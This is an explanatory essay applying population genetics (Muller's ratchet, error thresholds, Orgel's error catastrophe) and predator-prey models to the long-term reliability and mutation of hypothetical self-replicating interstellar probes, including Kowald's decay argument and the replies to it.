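# Muller's ratchet and the decay of self-replicating probe lineages

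## Copying errors and the one-way loss of undamaged copies

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that would travel to another star, mine an asteroid or moon there, build working copies of itself from the material, and launch them toward other stars. Nobody has built one. The idea comes up in discussions of the far future and the search for other civilisations because each copy could make more copies, so a single launch might eventually put a probe at every star in the galaxy.

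That conclusion depends on the quality of the copies. The probes at the far side of the galaxy would come at the end of a long chain of copyings, and any small mistake would pass to every probe further along the chain. Biologists have worked on a very similar problem since the 1960s. In organisms that reproduce without sex, harmful mutations can build up because the population loses its least-damaged members by chance and can almost never get them back. Biologists call this one-way loss Muller's ratchet. The ratchet might not operate in a population of machines, or might operate too slowly to matter, and copying errors could also have effects other than degrading the machines.

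### A machine that carries its own description

Many writers call such a craft a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, although his own work dealt with the logic of self-reproduction, not spacecraft. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, he wanted to know how complicated machines could evolve from simple ones. Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* describes von Neumann's answer as a machine with three working parts and a tape. A constructor reads the description of a machine on the tape and builds that machine. A copier duplicates the tape mark by mark, without interpreting it. A controller runs the copier, then the constructor, then attaches the new tape to the new machine and releases them. If the tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller themselves, the result is a second complete machine with its own tape, which can repeat the process.

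So the machine uses its tape in two ways, as instructions and as a plain string of marks to copy. Von Neumann also considered a machine that would copy itself by inspecting its own parts, without a tape. He preferred the tape because a description stays still while a copier reads it, whereas a working machine moves and reacts, and because a line of symbols is much easier to copy than a three-dimensional object.

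In a probe, the blueprint plays the part of the tape. It is the stored description from which the probe builds its copies, and the counterpart of a genome. (Von Neumann thought the tape should list the steps of construction, not the finished pieces and how they fit together. "Blueprint" covers both here.)

The tape can also describe extra equipment that plays no part in reproduction. If an error changes only the description of that equipment, the machine still copies itself, and all its descendants inherit the altered equipment. Von Neumann wanted this property because it lets his machines evolve, but it may be a drawback in a probe. A probe's extra equipment would include the telescope and the radio, and it might well include any limit, meaning a built-in restriction on where, when or how often the probe may copy itself. An error in the description of a limit could disable the limit and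 leave the copying machinery intact.

Errors in the copying machinery differ from other errors, and a probe has a lot of this machinery. Taylor contrasts von Neumann's machine with Tierra, a software world in which short programs copy themselves in a computer's memory. The operating system provides most of the machinery that interprets a Tierran program, so an error in the program doesn't damage that machinery. A probe at an asteroid has no such system to rely on, so its blueprint has to describe its own mines, furnaces and chip factories, and an error can occur anywhere in that description.

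### Errors that descendants inherit

An error in a probe's blueprint, such as a wrong digit in the antenna's specification, is heritable whether it arose during copying or was caused by a cosmic ray in transit. A dented antenna handicaps only the probe that has it, because the blueprint used to build its copies still specifies a straight one.

How such an error affects a lineage (a probe with its line of ancestors, or all the descendants of one probe) depends on how it changes fitness. A probe's fitness is the number of working descendants it launches, meaning those that can reach a star and copy themselves. Luck makes this number vary even between probes with identical blueprints, so blueprints are best compared by their average fitness.

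Some errors are lethal. If the description of the furnace no longer yields a furnace, the probe launches no copies and the error disappears with it. Lethal errors are wasteful but do little lasting harm. They cannot advance the ratchet, as Lynch, Burger and colleagues pointed out in *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations* (1993), and they could wipe out a population only if every member suffered one in the same generation.

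Mild errors are the most dangerous because a probe that has one can keep copying itself, and every copy has the fault from the start. A harmful error usually lowers the number of working descendants without bringing it to zero. For example, a probe whose navigation wastes a little fuel might launch 49 copies in the time a sound probe launches 50, and it would pass most inspections.

Neutral errors, such as a changed symbol in a stretch of memory that nothing reads, do not affect the number of descendants a probe leaves. Beneficial errors increase it. They are rare because a random change to a working machine seldom improves it. "Beneficial" refers only to the number of descendants, so a beneficial error can be one that the probe's designers would consider a disaster. For example, if the blueprint limits each probe to ten copies and an error deletes that limit, the altered probe is fitter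 than its parent. It is an escape variant, a probe whose errors have disabled a limit but left it able to copy itself.

### Drift and recombination

Fitness is an average, and small populations do not follow averages closely. Suppose a region has room for ten probes at a time, and the next ten are each copied from a randomly chosen member of the present ten. The chance that a particular probe leaves no copies is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that a particular pair both leave none is about 11%, and for a particular five it is about one in a thousand. Genetic drift is change in a population's make-up that occurs only because some members happen to leave descendants and others do not.

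Drift can easily outweigh a small difference in quality. If that one probe has a fitness 2% higher than the other nine, its chance of leaving no copies falls only from about 35% to about 34%. A whole class of slightly better probes would almost certainly persist in a population of millions, but a class of one or two can easily be lost by chance, however good its blueprint.

Recombination, the mixing of genetic material from two sources, can rebuild an error-free copy from two damaged ones. Suppose a blueprint has ten chapters, and one probe has an error in chapter 3 while another has an error in chapter 7. Combining chapters 1 to 5 from the second probe with chapters 6 to 10 from the first produces a blueprint with no errors. The leftover chapters make a blueprint with both errors, so the population carries the same total damage, but it is now concentrated in one copy, which will tend to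 leave fewer descendants. No one needs to know which chapters are faulty, but the two probes must have their errors in different places.

Recombination helps when some combination of sound and faulty parts is missing from the population, a condition Felsenstein (1988) discusses in *Sex and the Evolution of Recombination*. In an infinitely large population where errors occur independently, every combination already exists in its expected proportion, including the one with no faults. Shuffling then breaks up as many good combinations as it creates, and the population as a whole stays the same. In a finite population, drift can easily eliminate the error-free combination.

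### Ten probes and one click

In another example, a population of ten probes has already accumulated copying errors. One probe still has an error-free blueprint, four carry one harmful error each, three carry two, and two carry three, with the errors scattered over different parts of the blueprint. The probes with the fewest errors form the least-loaded class, which currently contains only the error-free probe.

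On its way to the next star, that probe hits a grain of dust and breaks up, an accident unrelated to its blueprint. The error-free class could also have been lost through copying. Lively (2024) notes in *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* that the least-loaded members may reproduce and still vanish as a class if every one of their offspring picks up a new mutation. Either way, no error-free blueprint remains and the best probes now carry one error, which is one click of the ratchet.

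Together, the surviving probes still hold all the information needed to restore an undamaged blueprint. One has faulty navigation and a sound furnace, while another has the reverse. Two such probes could assemble an error-free blueprint by exchanging sections. A diagram in *Muller's Ratchet*, a page on the biology teaching site Biology as Poetry, illustrates the same situation in genes, in which the original genotype disappears from the population but each of its component genes survives in at least one individual. But these probes never exchange anything, so each can pass on only what it has, plus any new errors it makes.

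An exact reversal of the error would also work, but if the blueprint has a billion symbols and errors strike at random, the next error has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the symbol that needs fixing. *Biological species is the only possible form of existence for higher organisms*, a paper on the evolution of sex, makes the same point about genes. A change in a single letter of DNA is about as likely as its reversal, but a gene has so many letters that restoring a lost function is thousands of times less likely than damaging it.

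The four one-error probes are now the least damaged, and their class is more vulnerable than before because it no longer gains members from the error-free probe, some of whose copies acquired a first error. New errors and accidents still reduce the class, so in time it too is lost, and the two-error class becomes the least damaged. Probes with fewer errors still leave more descendants on average, but selection can only multiply blueprints that are present, so it cannot restore the error-free one.

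The class with the most errors can die out by chance, just as the class with the fewest can, but new errors among the next-worst members soon refill it. The class with the fewest errors has no such source of replacements, so the whole population drifts toward more damage.

Damage to fitness is slightly less permanent than damage to the blueprint. A compensatory mutation restores fitness lost to an earlier harmful error without reversing that error, as when a second steering fault cancels the first. Lynch and colleagues allow for both compensatory mutations and exact reversals and treat them as rare, but it is hard to say how rare they would be in a machine.

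### Where the idea came from

Hermann Joseph Muller was an American geneticist best known, according to Carlson's *Hermann Joseph Muller* (2009), as the founder of radiation genetics, the work that won him a Nobel Prize in 1946. In 1964 he contributed an invited paper, *The Relation of Recombination to Mutational Advance*, to a journal's first issue. Felsenstein quotes the paper as saying that "an asexual population incorporates a kind of ratchet mechanism".

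Muller reasoned in 1964 that no line in the population can ever have fewer mutations than the least-mutated lines already have. Joseph Felsenstein named this "Muller's ratchet" in his 1974 paper *The Evolutionary Advantage of Recombination*.

Felsenstein also connected the ratchet to an older argument. Ronald Fisher in 1930 and Muller himself in 1932 had proposed that recombination helps a population by bringing together favourable mutations that arise in different individuals. Without recombination, those mutations can only compete. Felsenstein argued that the ratchet has the same cause, even though it concerns harmful mutations. In both cases, chance leaves a finite population without a useful combination of genes, which in the ratchet is the undamaged original, and recombination can supply it.

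The ratchet can operate too slowly to matter, and he was cautious about its strength. By 1988 he could cite work by the mathematician John Haigh showing that it favours recombination only weakly under many conditions.

### Three processes that resemble the ratchet

The chemist Manfred Eigen described the error threshold in 1971 while studying how early self-copying molecules could have kept their information. Suppose the best blueprint launches ten copies in the time that any damaged one launches five. If eight of the ten are exact, the best blueprint's share of the population grows. If only four are, its share shrinks every generation, and selection can no longer preserve the sequence. This loss doesn't depend on chance, so it would happen even in an infinite population.

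The ratchet is harder to distinguish from loss through new errors when errors are frequent. An approximation by Lynch and colleagues implies that, when the least-loaded class has one member, loss through new errors is about a quarter as likely as loss through drift if the average copy gains 0.1 harmful errors, and about 1.7 times as likely if it gains one.

The ratchet may lead to mutational meltdown. Harmful errors eventually shrink the population, drift grows stronger in the smaller population, and errors build up even faster, until the population goes extinct.

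A manufacturing error catastrophe can happen even when every probe carries flawless instructions. A slightly worn lathe cuts slightly inaccurate parts for the next lathe, which cuts worse ones, and the errors compound with each generation.

Two tests separate most of these cases:

| Process | Would an unlimited population prevent it? | Would perfect copying of the blueprint prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
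| Muller's ratchet | Yes | Yes |
| Error threshold | No | Yes |
| Mutational meltdown | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturing error catastrophe | Not if every lineage loses accuracy | No |

### Decay, runaway or stable copying

This leaves three possible outcomes for probes. Under decay, damage accumulates until lineages stop producing working descendants, and the expansion stalls. Under runaway, an escape variant leaves more descendants than the probes whose limits still work, and eventually outnumbers them. Under stable copying, errors are so rare, or repair so reliable, that the last probe carries essentially the same blueprint as the first.

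Most lineages might decay while one escapes, and the escaped lineage would keep making copying errors. A runaway could start from a single probe, but decay would end an expansion only if it reached every lineage.

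## The view that probe lineages wear out

In *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, Kowald (2015) proposed the manufacturing error catastrophe, in which imperfect tools build worse ones, as an answer to the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that the galaxy is old enough for another civilisation's craft to have reached the solar system long ago, yet nobody has found one. Self-replicating probes make this absence harder to explain because they could copy themselves at almost any moon or asteroid and would keep following their program whatever happened to their builders. Kowald thought a large asteroid was a likely landing place, but when he wrote, NASA's Dawn spacecraft had visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt, and had found no sign of a probe.

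His explanation was that probes wear out before they get this far. Many civilisations may have launched them, and each civilisation would now be at the centre of a small sphere of probes.

### A small loss at every copying

Kowald stressed that the tools could lose accuracy in this way without a single bit changing in the probe's computers. Too little is known about replicating machines for a realistic model, so he offered what he called a toy model.

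It has two formulas. The first gives the functional status S of a probe after n generations, where a perfect machine has a status of 1:

S(n) = qⁿ

The quality parameter q is the share of function that survives each copying. The second formula gives the time T that a probe needs to copy itself:

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

S_d is the level at which building stops, and k sets the overall speed. As S falls towards S_d, the denominator approaches zero and the copying time grows without limit.

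Kowald chose q = 0.95, so each copying loses 5% of the remaining function. With his values of S_d = 0.1 and k = 425, the first generation takes 500 years to copy itself, the tenth about 850, the twentieth about 1,640 and the fortieth nearly 15,000. The lineage ends at the 45th generation, when S falls below 0.1.

To turn generations into distance, he assumed that stars are 5 light-years apart and that probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, so each hop adds 500 years of travel. The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. They never get beyond 225 light-years, a distance that probes without any loss would cover in 45,000 years.

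The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement of any machine, and the result depends heavily on it. With everything else unchanged, smaller losses give these ranges:

| Function kept at each copying (q) | Generations before building stops | Range in light-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 45 | 225 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 1,150 |
| 0.999 | 2,300 | 11,500 |
| 0.9999 | 23,000 | 115,000 |

The galaxy's disc is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a loss of one part in ten thousand would let the probes cross it. They would still slow down on the way, taking about 63 million years compared with 20 million for probes that never deteriorate, but both figures are small next to the age of the galaxy.

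Longer hops would help as much as better machining, because the model limits copying depth, the number of successive copies from the first probe to a given descendant. Even with a 5% loss, probes that travelled 50 light-years at a time would get 2,250 light-years from home.

### Why builders might accept the loss

Kowald accepted that engineers could avoid the problem, because living cells copy themselves indefinitely and a sufficiently accurate probe could too. He claimed that nobody would have a reason to build such a probe.

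He imagined the probe as the last in a series of profitable steps. Remote-controlled machines would build a moon base, autonomous ones would mine the asteroids, and engineers would then add equipment that turns ore into machine parts. A craft with that equipment could build telescopes or early-warning stations at a nearby star. With the right blueprints, it could also build another craft, so the builders would reach more of the nearby stars for very little extra effort.

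Distant stars would be worth less to the probes' builders. Such stars pose less of a military threat, each additional planetary system adds less to science, and even without errors, probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. Kowald guessed that intelligent beings live a few thousand years at most, even if they have abolished ageing and die only from accidents and disease.

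Such builders would want fast replication. Very poor accuracy makes replication slow or impossible, because the intermediate machinery hardly works. Very high accuracy also slows replication, because the probe rejects more parts and has to build more elaborate tools and inspection equipment. The fastest design lies between these extremes. Kowald placed its accuracy below the level a lineage needs to last forever, reasoning that builders could save time by slightly relaxing the accuracy of an everlasting design.

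This last step is doubtful. Lowering the accuracy saves time only if the design is more accurate than the fastest one, and Kowald sketched the curve without calculating where its lowest point falls. If the fastest design is already accurate enough to last, builders who chose it for its speed would also get an everlasting probe.

By his own figures, poor workmanship soon stops saving time. In the toy model, the first five copyings take 2,800 years in total, or about 560 each. A probe that lost nothing but always needed 560 years would catch up by 25 light-years, and one that needed 660 years would catch up by 50. By 200 light-years, the deteriorating probes have averaged more than 3,000 years per copying. Builders who cared only about their nearest neighbours might still accept the loss, but only if they were very impatient or precision were very expensive. They could also accept a smaller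 loss, since a probe that lost 1% at each copying would still reach more than a thousand light-years.

The argument also has to hold for every civilisation, because a single exception could fill the galaxy with probes. Kowald based it on finite lives and finite resources, which he took to be universal. But beings limited in both ways might still plan for the distant future. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives the death of a civilisation's star as an obvious motive for interstellar exploration, and points out that later generations of probes require nothing from the senders.

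### The separate case from Muller's ratchet

Muller's ratchet plays no part in Kowald's toy model. Every probe of a given generation has the same functional status, so better probes don't compete with worse ones for places, and drift has no least-loaded class to eliminate. The blueprint also stays perfect. An unlimited population would stop the ratchet, but population size has no effect on the rate of decay in this model.

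The ratchet could still wear out a lineage by another route. An argument for decay on this basis needs six premises:

1. Probes sometimes pass on errors in the blueprint.
2. Many of these errors are harmful but mild, so the probes that carry them keep reproducing.
3. Probes neither exchange sections of the blueprint nor restore them from a sound copy.
4. So few probes compete with one another that drift repeatedly eliminates the least-loaded class.
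5. Exact reversals and compensatory mutations are too rare to make up for the damage.
6. The ratchet clicks fast enough that, before the expansion is complete, the average probe leaves less than one working descendant.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false, and engineers could try to make some of them false. For example, error-correcting storage would make heritable errors rarer, and a master copy of the blueprint would let a probe undo them. Neither would correct a lathe that has drifted, so a designer who had stopped the ratchet would still have to deal with Kowald's problem.

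Competition might slow the decay that Kowald described. Real daughters would not all lose exactly 5%. The better-made ones would copy themselves sooner and could occupy more of the nearby stars. If their own daughters inherited the better workmanship, selection would favour it.

### Orgel's feedback loop

The idea of tools that build worse tools comes from cell biology. A cell makes its proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that read a working copy of a gene and join amino acids in the order it specifies. Ribosomes consist partly of proteins, so they help to make the next ribosomes. They also make mistakes. Orgel (1963), in *The Maintenance of the Accuracy of Protein Synthesis*, asked whether those mistakes could compound, with faulty machinery making still faultier machinery until the cell dies. He thought this might explain ageing.

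Orgel published a correction in 1970. *Clonal Selection in Cultured Human Fibroblasts*, a study of errors in human cells, describes the refined view that errors could settle at a new steady level instead of running away, leaving the cells alive and growing. Hoffmann in 1974, and Kirkwood and Holliday in 1975, modelled the process mathematically. In Kowald's summary of these models, accuracy collapses if it starts below a critical threshold and otherwise converges on a steady value.

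A simple map from one generation to the next shows how both outcomes can arise. If the machinery of one generation makes x errors per thousand parts, suppose the next makes

a + bx

Here a is the number of errors per thousand that even perfect machinery would make, and b measures how strongly faults in the old machinery carry over into the new. If b is below 1, the error rate settles at a / (1 − b). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, successive generations make 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 errors per thousand, and the rate levels off at 2. With a = 1 and b = 1.2, the rate goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4, and reaches about 187 by the twentieth generation. If b itself rises as the machinery gets worse, the same system can recover from a small disturbance but collapse after a large one.

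Kowald's toy model is the borderline case. A probe's damage here is the number of 5% losses it has accumulated. Each generation inherits all of its parent's losses and adds one more. This is the same map with a = 1 and b = 1, so nothing brings a probe back towards its blueprint.

Correcting a small share of the damage prevents collapse. If inspection removes a tenth of the accumulated damage at each copying, b falls to 0.9 and the damage levels off at ten losses. The functional status then settles near 0.6, each copying takes about 850 years, and the lineage can continue indefinitely. Removing only 2.3% of the damage would also prevent collapse, but each copying would take more than 50,000 years. A steady 5% loss from bad workmanship is therefore fatal only when almost none of the inherited damage is corrected.

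### Bacteria with faulty ribosomes

Biologists have tested the feedback loop directly. Gallant and co-workers gave the bacterium *Escherichia coli* streptomycin, an antibiotic that makes bacterial ribosomes misread their instructions more often, and followed the error rate over time. According to *Clonal Selection in Cultured Human Fibroblasts*, errors could stabilise at 50 times the normal level without wiping out the growing cells, although the cells divided unusually slowly.

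This is good evidence that b can stay below 1 in a living cell, even one under heavy stress. The slow growth is also awkward for Kowald's design argument, because in these cells worse manufacture came with slower replication. (Streptomycin may slow growth in other ways too, so the comparison is loose.)

The figure of 50 came from one kind of mistake in one protein. Stikeleather, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Translation accuracy in E. coli*, measured nearly all the possible substitutions across the proteins they could detect and found about 2 errors per 1,000 amino acids. One strain they studied had altered ribosomes and had appeared error-prone in earlier tests, but its overall error rate did not differ significantly from the others. It made different mistakes, and the earlier tests had probably exaggerated its error rate because they measured only one type of misreading. The streptomycin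 result still shows a rate levelling off, but the total error rate may have risen by much less than a factor of 50.

*Protein aggregation as a bistable switch in bacterial cell fate* cites a model in which 20–23% of newly made proteins contain at least one wrong amino acid, even in untreated *E. coli*. *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover* puts the error rate of protein production at a thousand to a hundred thousand times that of DNA copying. Cells have evidently copied their DNA accurately while making proteins with many errors for a very long time.

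Collapse may still be possible at higher error rates. Streptomycin and related antibiotics kill bacteria by making protein synthesis less accurate, though the deaths need not involve errors that grow from one generation of ribosomes to the next.

Orgel's idea has found little support as a theory of ageing. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* lists tests from the 1980s that found no significant rise in errors in human cells after many divisions or in the livers of ageing mice. Warner writes in *Theories of Biological Aging* that biologists no longer regard error catastrophe as a viable theory.

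It is much less clear how far the bacterial results apply to probes. A ribosome chooses among 20 kinds of amino acid, and every molecule of a given kind is identical, so a protein with the right sequence starts out as good as any earlier copy. A lathe can be off by any amount, so it can make the right part slightly too thin. Cells also break down many of their faulty proteins, and their lineages can survive the loss of some offspring. Marinko argues in *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) that life made replication easy by tolerating enormous error, while a probe has to build a specified machine to specified tolerances within decades.

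In cells, manufacturing errors can also damage the blueprint. Proteins copy the DNA, as *Mutations in ribosomal protein uS5 alter translation fidelity and mutagenesis* notes, so badly made proteins may copy it less accurately. Ren, Rahman and Humayun (1999), in *Escherichia coli Cells Exposed to Streptomycin Display a Mutator Phenotype*, found that streptomycin raised the rate of mutation at a damaged site in DNA. Similarly, a probe with worn electronics might make more mistakes copying its blueprint, which would speed up any ratchet.

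### Faults that tools pass on

A dent in a tool that a probe uses to build the next probe may be passed on, unlike a dent in its antenna. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix on what he called "physical mutation", in which a fault in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same fault, even though the blueprint hasn't changed.

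They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other copies of the protein misfold in the same way. He imagined a lever arm with a defect that doesn't break it but reappears in every arm made with its help. The defect would be heritable even though it isn't in the instructions.

This is more specific than the general loss of quality in Kowald's model. Different lineages could inherit different faults, some worse than others, and the probes with the fewest inherited tool faults could disappear by chance. Physical mutations could in principle drive a ratchet of their own. A checksum, a short number calculated from the blueprint to reveal changes in it, would not detect them.

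To stop replicators from evolving, Freitas and Merkle recommend a fragile design, in which small changes reliably leave a machine unable to reproduce. Such a design would also work against slow decay, because a fault that stops reproduction can't build up over generations. Worn bearings are harder to handle, because machines usually keep running when the wear is slight. The designer would have to deliberately make the probe reject slightly worn bearings, which requires a way to measure them.

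### Measuring against something that does not drift

Suppose every probe carries a gauge block, a piece of metal that serves as its standard of length, and makes its daughter's block by comparing it with its own. Each comparison is wrong by one micrometre. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and after 10,000 generations the block is typically wrong by about 100 micrometres. If the errors are always in the same direction, it is wrong by 10,000 micrometres, or one centimetre.

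Now suppose that every probe measures its new block against the wavelength of a particular kind of laser light instead of its parent's block. If the measurements are as accurate as before, the ten-thousandth block is off by one micrometre, just like the first. Freitas and Merkle report a classification by Luksha that distinguishes a replicator's close resemblance to its parent from close resemblance to a distant ancestor. The two can differ because small differences from each parent can add up to a large difference from the original.

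Physics offers several standards of this kind. Caesium atoms respond to microwaves of the same frequency at every star, and light in a vacuum always travels at the same speed. Scientists already use these two facts to define the second and the metre, so a probe could in principle recover both units wherever it landed.

Some gauges can be made accurate without an outside standard. Machinists, for example, can make a flat plate without a flat one to copy. If they scrape only two plates until they fit, one may be slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, so they scrape three until each fits both of the others, turning them now and then to catch any twist. All three must then be flat. This method makes plates flatter than any the workshop had before, and today's precise lathes all descend from much cruder machines, so there is no general law that a tool's products must be worse than the tool.

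In the map, measurement of this kind lowers b. For length, flatness and time it could lower b almost to zero, because hardly any of the new part's error comes from the old one. This is probably the strongest objection to the view that lineages must wear out. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on a personal website, proposes the same general approach, with coding theory for errors of information and metrology, feedback control and testing for physical errors.

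However, a fixed constant is useful only to a probe that can measure it. The probe would have to build lasers, detectors and clocks as well as the parts they check. If a clock fails, or disagrees with two others made separately, the probe can detect the fault and rebuild the clock. A fault in their shared design or manufacturing process could cause the same error in all three.

Many important properties are also harder to measure than length. The probe would need to check whether an alloy had the right composition, whether a weld contained hidden cracks and whether a chip was pure enough. It could test some properties by use, for example by pulling a sample of cable until it breaks and comparing its strength with the blueprint's requirement instead of the parent's cable. But a probe can correct only the properties it tests, so any property its designers overlooked could drift for generations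 until it caused a failure.

### Replies to Kowald

Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes would protect the blueprint and so eliminate any cumulative error catastrophe. That does not meet the objection, because Kowald's catastrophe happens even with a perfect blueprint. Ellery adds that precision measurement and calibration may maintain the quality of manufacture. This is the relevant remedy, but he supports it only by citing a popular history of precision engineering, and he doesn't work out how accurate the instruments would have to be or how a probe would rebuild them.

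An older design suggests that the time needed for inspection might be acceptable. Kowald's starting figure of 500 years per copying is similar to a 1980 estimate by Robert Freitas. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes Freitas's probe as carrying a 450-tonne factory with equipment that included repair robots and verification machines. If the 500 years already allows for that equipment, Kowald's builders would save less time by leaving inspection out, although those machines might not have been accurate enough to hold off decay forever.

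In *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, Ashworth (2022) examines the wider claim that probes must fail after a certain number of generations. He considers growth rates, propulsion, the size of the industrial base a probe carries and the motives of its builders, and concludes that probes may spread freely through the galaxy if the initial conditions are favourable. Ellery cites him for the point that expansion continues as long as replication outpaces failure.

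The condition makes individual failures much less important. If each probe launches four daughters and two-thirds of them fail, it still leaves 1.33 working descendants on average, and the population grows. But if the failure rate climbs to 80% in later generations, that average falls to 0.8 and the population shrinks. In Kowald's model, the condition holds at the start but eventually stops holding, so a high birth rate answers his argument only if something keeps the failure rate steady.

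### Ageing parts and imported parts

A parent probe can deteriorate during the voyage, and measurement cannot prevent this. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, points out that engineers have almost no data on machines older than about 50 years, the age of the Voyager spacecraft, while a slow interstellar crossing might take tens of thousands of years. Over such times radiation damages materials and makes them brittle, and solder joints change as atoms slowly diffuse through them. Metal surfaces can weld together in a vacuum, and the repair equipment ages too.

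Ageing of a probe's parts differs from the decay in Kowald's model. A daughter probe is built from new parts, so it doesn't automatically inherit its parent's brittle joints. Ageing at a constant rate raises the share of probes that fail on the way, but more launches could make up for that. Ageing becomes a problem for the lineage when it damages the tools, instruments or records that the parent needs for copying. Travel speed matters a great deal because slower probes age for longer between stars, and Kowald's probes spend only 500 years on each crossing.

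Marinko also doubts that a probe could make all of its own parts. He cites a 1980 NASA study that assumed a factory could make 90–96% of its components and would import the rest, which engineers call vitamins. These are the parts that are hardest to make, such as computer chips and precision bearings. One of his readers suggested a factory ship that carries a stock of them from star to star, and Marinko replied that such a ship would stop when the stock ran out. A branching family of probes would reach that limit sooner. If each probe built two daughters and divided its remaining stock between them, a thousand sets of parts would run out in fewer than ten generations, even if the last probes were as well made as the first.

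Even if a probe could make all its own parts and measure their dimensions in seconds, it would have trouble checking how long they would last. It could not test a bearing for 10,000 years before using it, so it would have to rely on short tests under harsher conditions and a theory of how the results scale up. If a subtle change in manufacture shortened a part's life without affecting those tests, the probe would pass the part, and the fault would appear only on the way to the next star.

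## The view that some probes would escape their limits

Kowald's lineages end because each probe is worse at copying itself than its parent. An older worry is that an error could disable the limits on a probe's replication but leave its copying machinery intact.

This view arose in an argument over whether other civilisations exist. Around 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler estimated that self-replicating probes could explore the galaxy in about 300 million years, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts. Since none had been found, he concluded that no other civilisations exist. Some readers of *Physics Today* objected in 1982. In letters summarised by Science Frontiers, they suggested that radiation in space might alter a probe's programs and memory, and with them its objectives.

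Carl Sagan and William Newman gave the best-known version of this objection in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, describes their fear that a mutation might lead the probes to wipe out their makers' home world or to exceed any reasonable limit on their own reproduction. In the second case, they would turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

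Sagan and Newman's argument did not require such mutations to be common. As Wiley reads them, they thought only that builders could not count on catching every mutation as probes copied themselves across a whole galaxy, which he estimates would take roughly 100 billion copies, or one per star.

According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, they also thought Tipler had underestimated how fast probes would multiply, and that by now the machines should have started to consume most of the galaxy's mass. This is less absurd than it sounds, because one object becomes more than a billion after thirty doublings, as the biologist Richard Dawkins points out in *The Replication Bomb*. A thousand-tonne probe that could use any kind of rock would need about 51 doublings to match the mass of the asteroid belt. That would take about 25,000 years if each copying took 500 years, Kowald's initial figure.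 The galaxy would take far longer, because the copies would have to travel. Robert Freitas thought both sides had assumed unrealistically capable machines, and that less capable ones would have no visible effect on the solar system.

Sagan and Newman concluded that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes and would try to destroy any it found. Like Kowald's claim about impatient builders, this has to hold for every civilisation. If even one were reckless, the prudent ones would have to find its probes faster than the probes multiplied. The asteroids are still here, so no unrestrained swarm has consumed them, but that could be because nobody built the probes or because the limits held.

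Wiley thinks Sagan and Newman imagined builders slightly more advanced than us who recklessly add self-replication to something like a present-day spacecraft, while Tipler's supporters imagined a highly intelligent machine that would notice if one of its offspring was dangerously abnormal. Tipler had already answered that engineers could make altered probes unable to reproduce. Ellery judges that the debate ended without a clear winner.

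### Probes that prey on other probes

In 2005, the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed a different kind of escape, in which some mutants would stop exploring and feed on the other probes. In Wiley's account of their argument, a food web could develop in one part of the galaxy and spread no further because its members were occupied with hunting one another. Chyba and Hand thought people tend to imagine such machines with fixed behaviour, although anything that evolves will change in whatever way helps it reproduce. They also doubted that anyone could choose the parameters of a predator-prey model for probes with much confidence.

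Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, built such a model anyway. He started from the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then in their simplest form

rate of change of x = αx − βxy

rate of change of y = δxy − γy

Prey multiply at rate α, and predators die at rate γ. Encounters between them remove prey (β) and produce new predators (δ), and become more frequent as either population grows. When predators are numerous, the prey decline. The predators then starve, the prey recover, and the cycle repeats.

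Forgan modelled a network of 500 stars, with probes able to move between them. At each star he used a version of these equations that capped the number of prey. He varied how the two populations grew and how freely they travelled. The populations cycled in some runs and levelled off in others, but over a wide range of values, too many prey probes survived for predation to explain why we see none.

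Ellery similarly argues that predation would make populations oscillate rather than die out. He puts the length of a cycle at 2π times the square root of the product of the two populations' characteristic times. If those times are 500 and 2,000 years, a cycle lasts about 6,300 years. However, the equations may overstate the probes' chances of survival. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, mention what ecologists call the attofox problem, after the prefix for a billionth of a billionth. In the equations, a population can shrink to a tiny fraction of one fox and still recover, whereas real foxes would be extinct.

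Chen and colleagues' main complaint about Forgan's model is that its predators starve without prey. Foxes can't eat grass, but a mutant probe could presumably still mine asteroids. They therefore added two terms:

rate of change of x = αx − βxy − Bx

rate of change of y = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

A is the rate at which predators multiply by mining, and B is the rate at which original probes turn into predators. A is assumed to exceed the predators' death rate γ.

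The predators now multiply whether or not they have prey, so they eventually become numerous enough that the originals lose more members than they gain, and from then on the originals can only decline. In Chen and colleagues' example (α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01, with 300 of each kind at the start), the originals quickly die out and the predators go on growing exponentially, at a rate comparable to that of probes that never mutated. The predators therefore fill the galaxy in place of the originals. Chen and colleagues expect the process to repeat whenever the new population produces predators of its own.

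These mutants win because of predation. Mining alone gives them a net growth rate of 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the originals. With both encounter terms set to zero and the other numbers unchanged, the mutants level off at about 4% of the number of originals.

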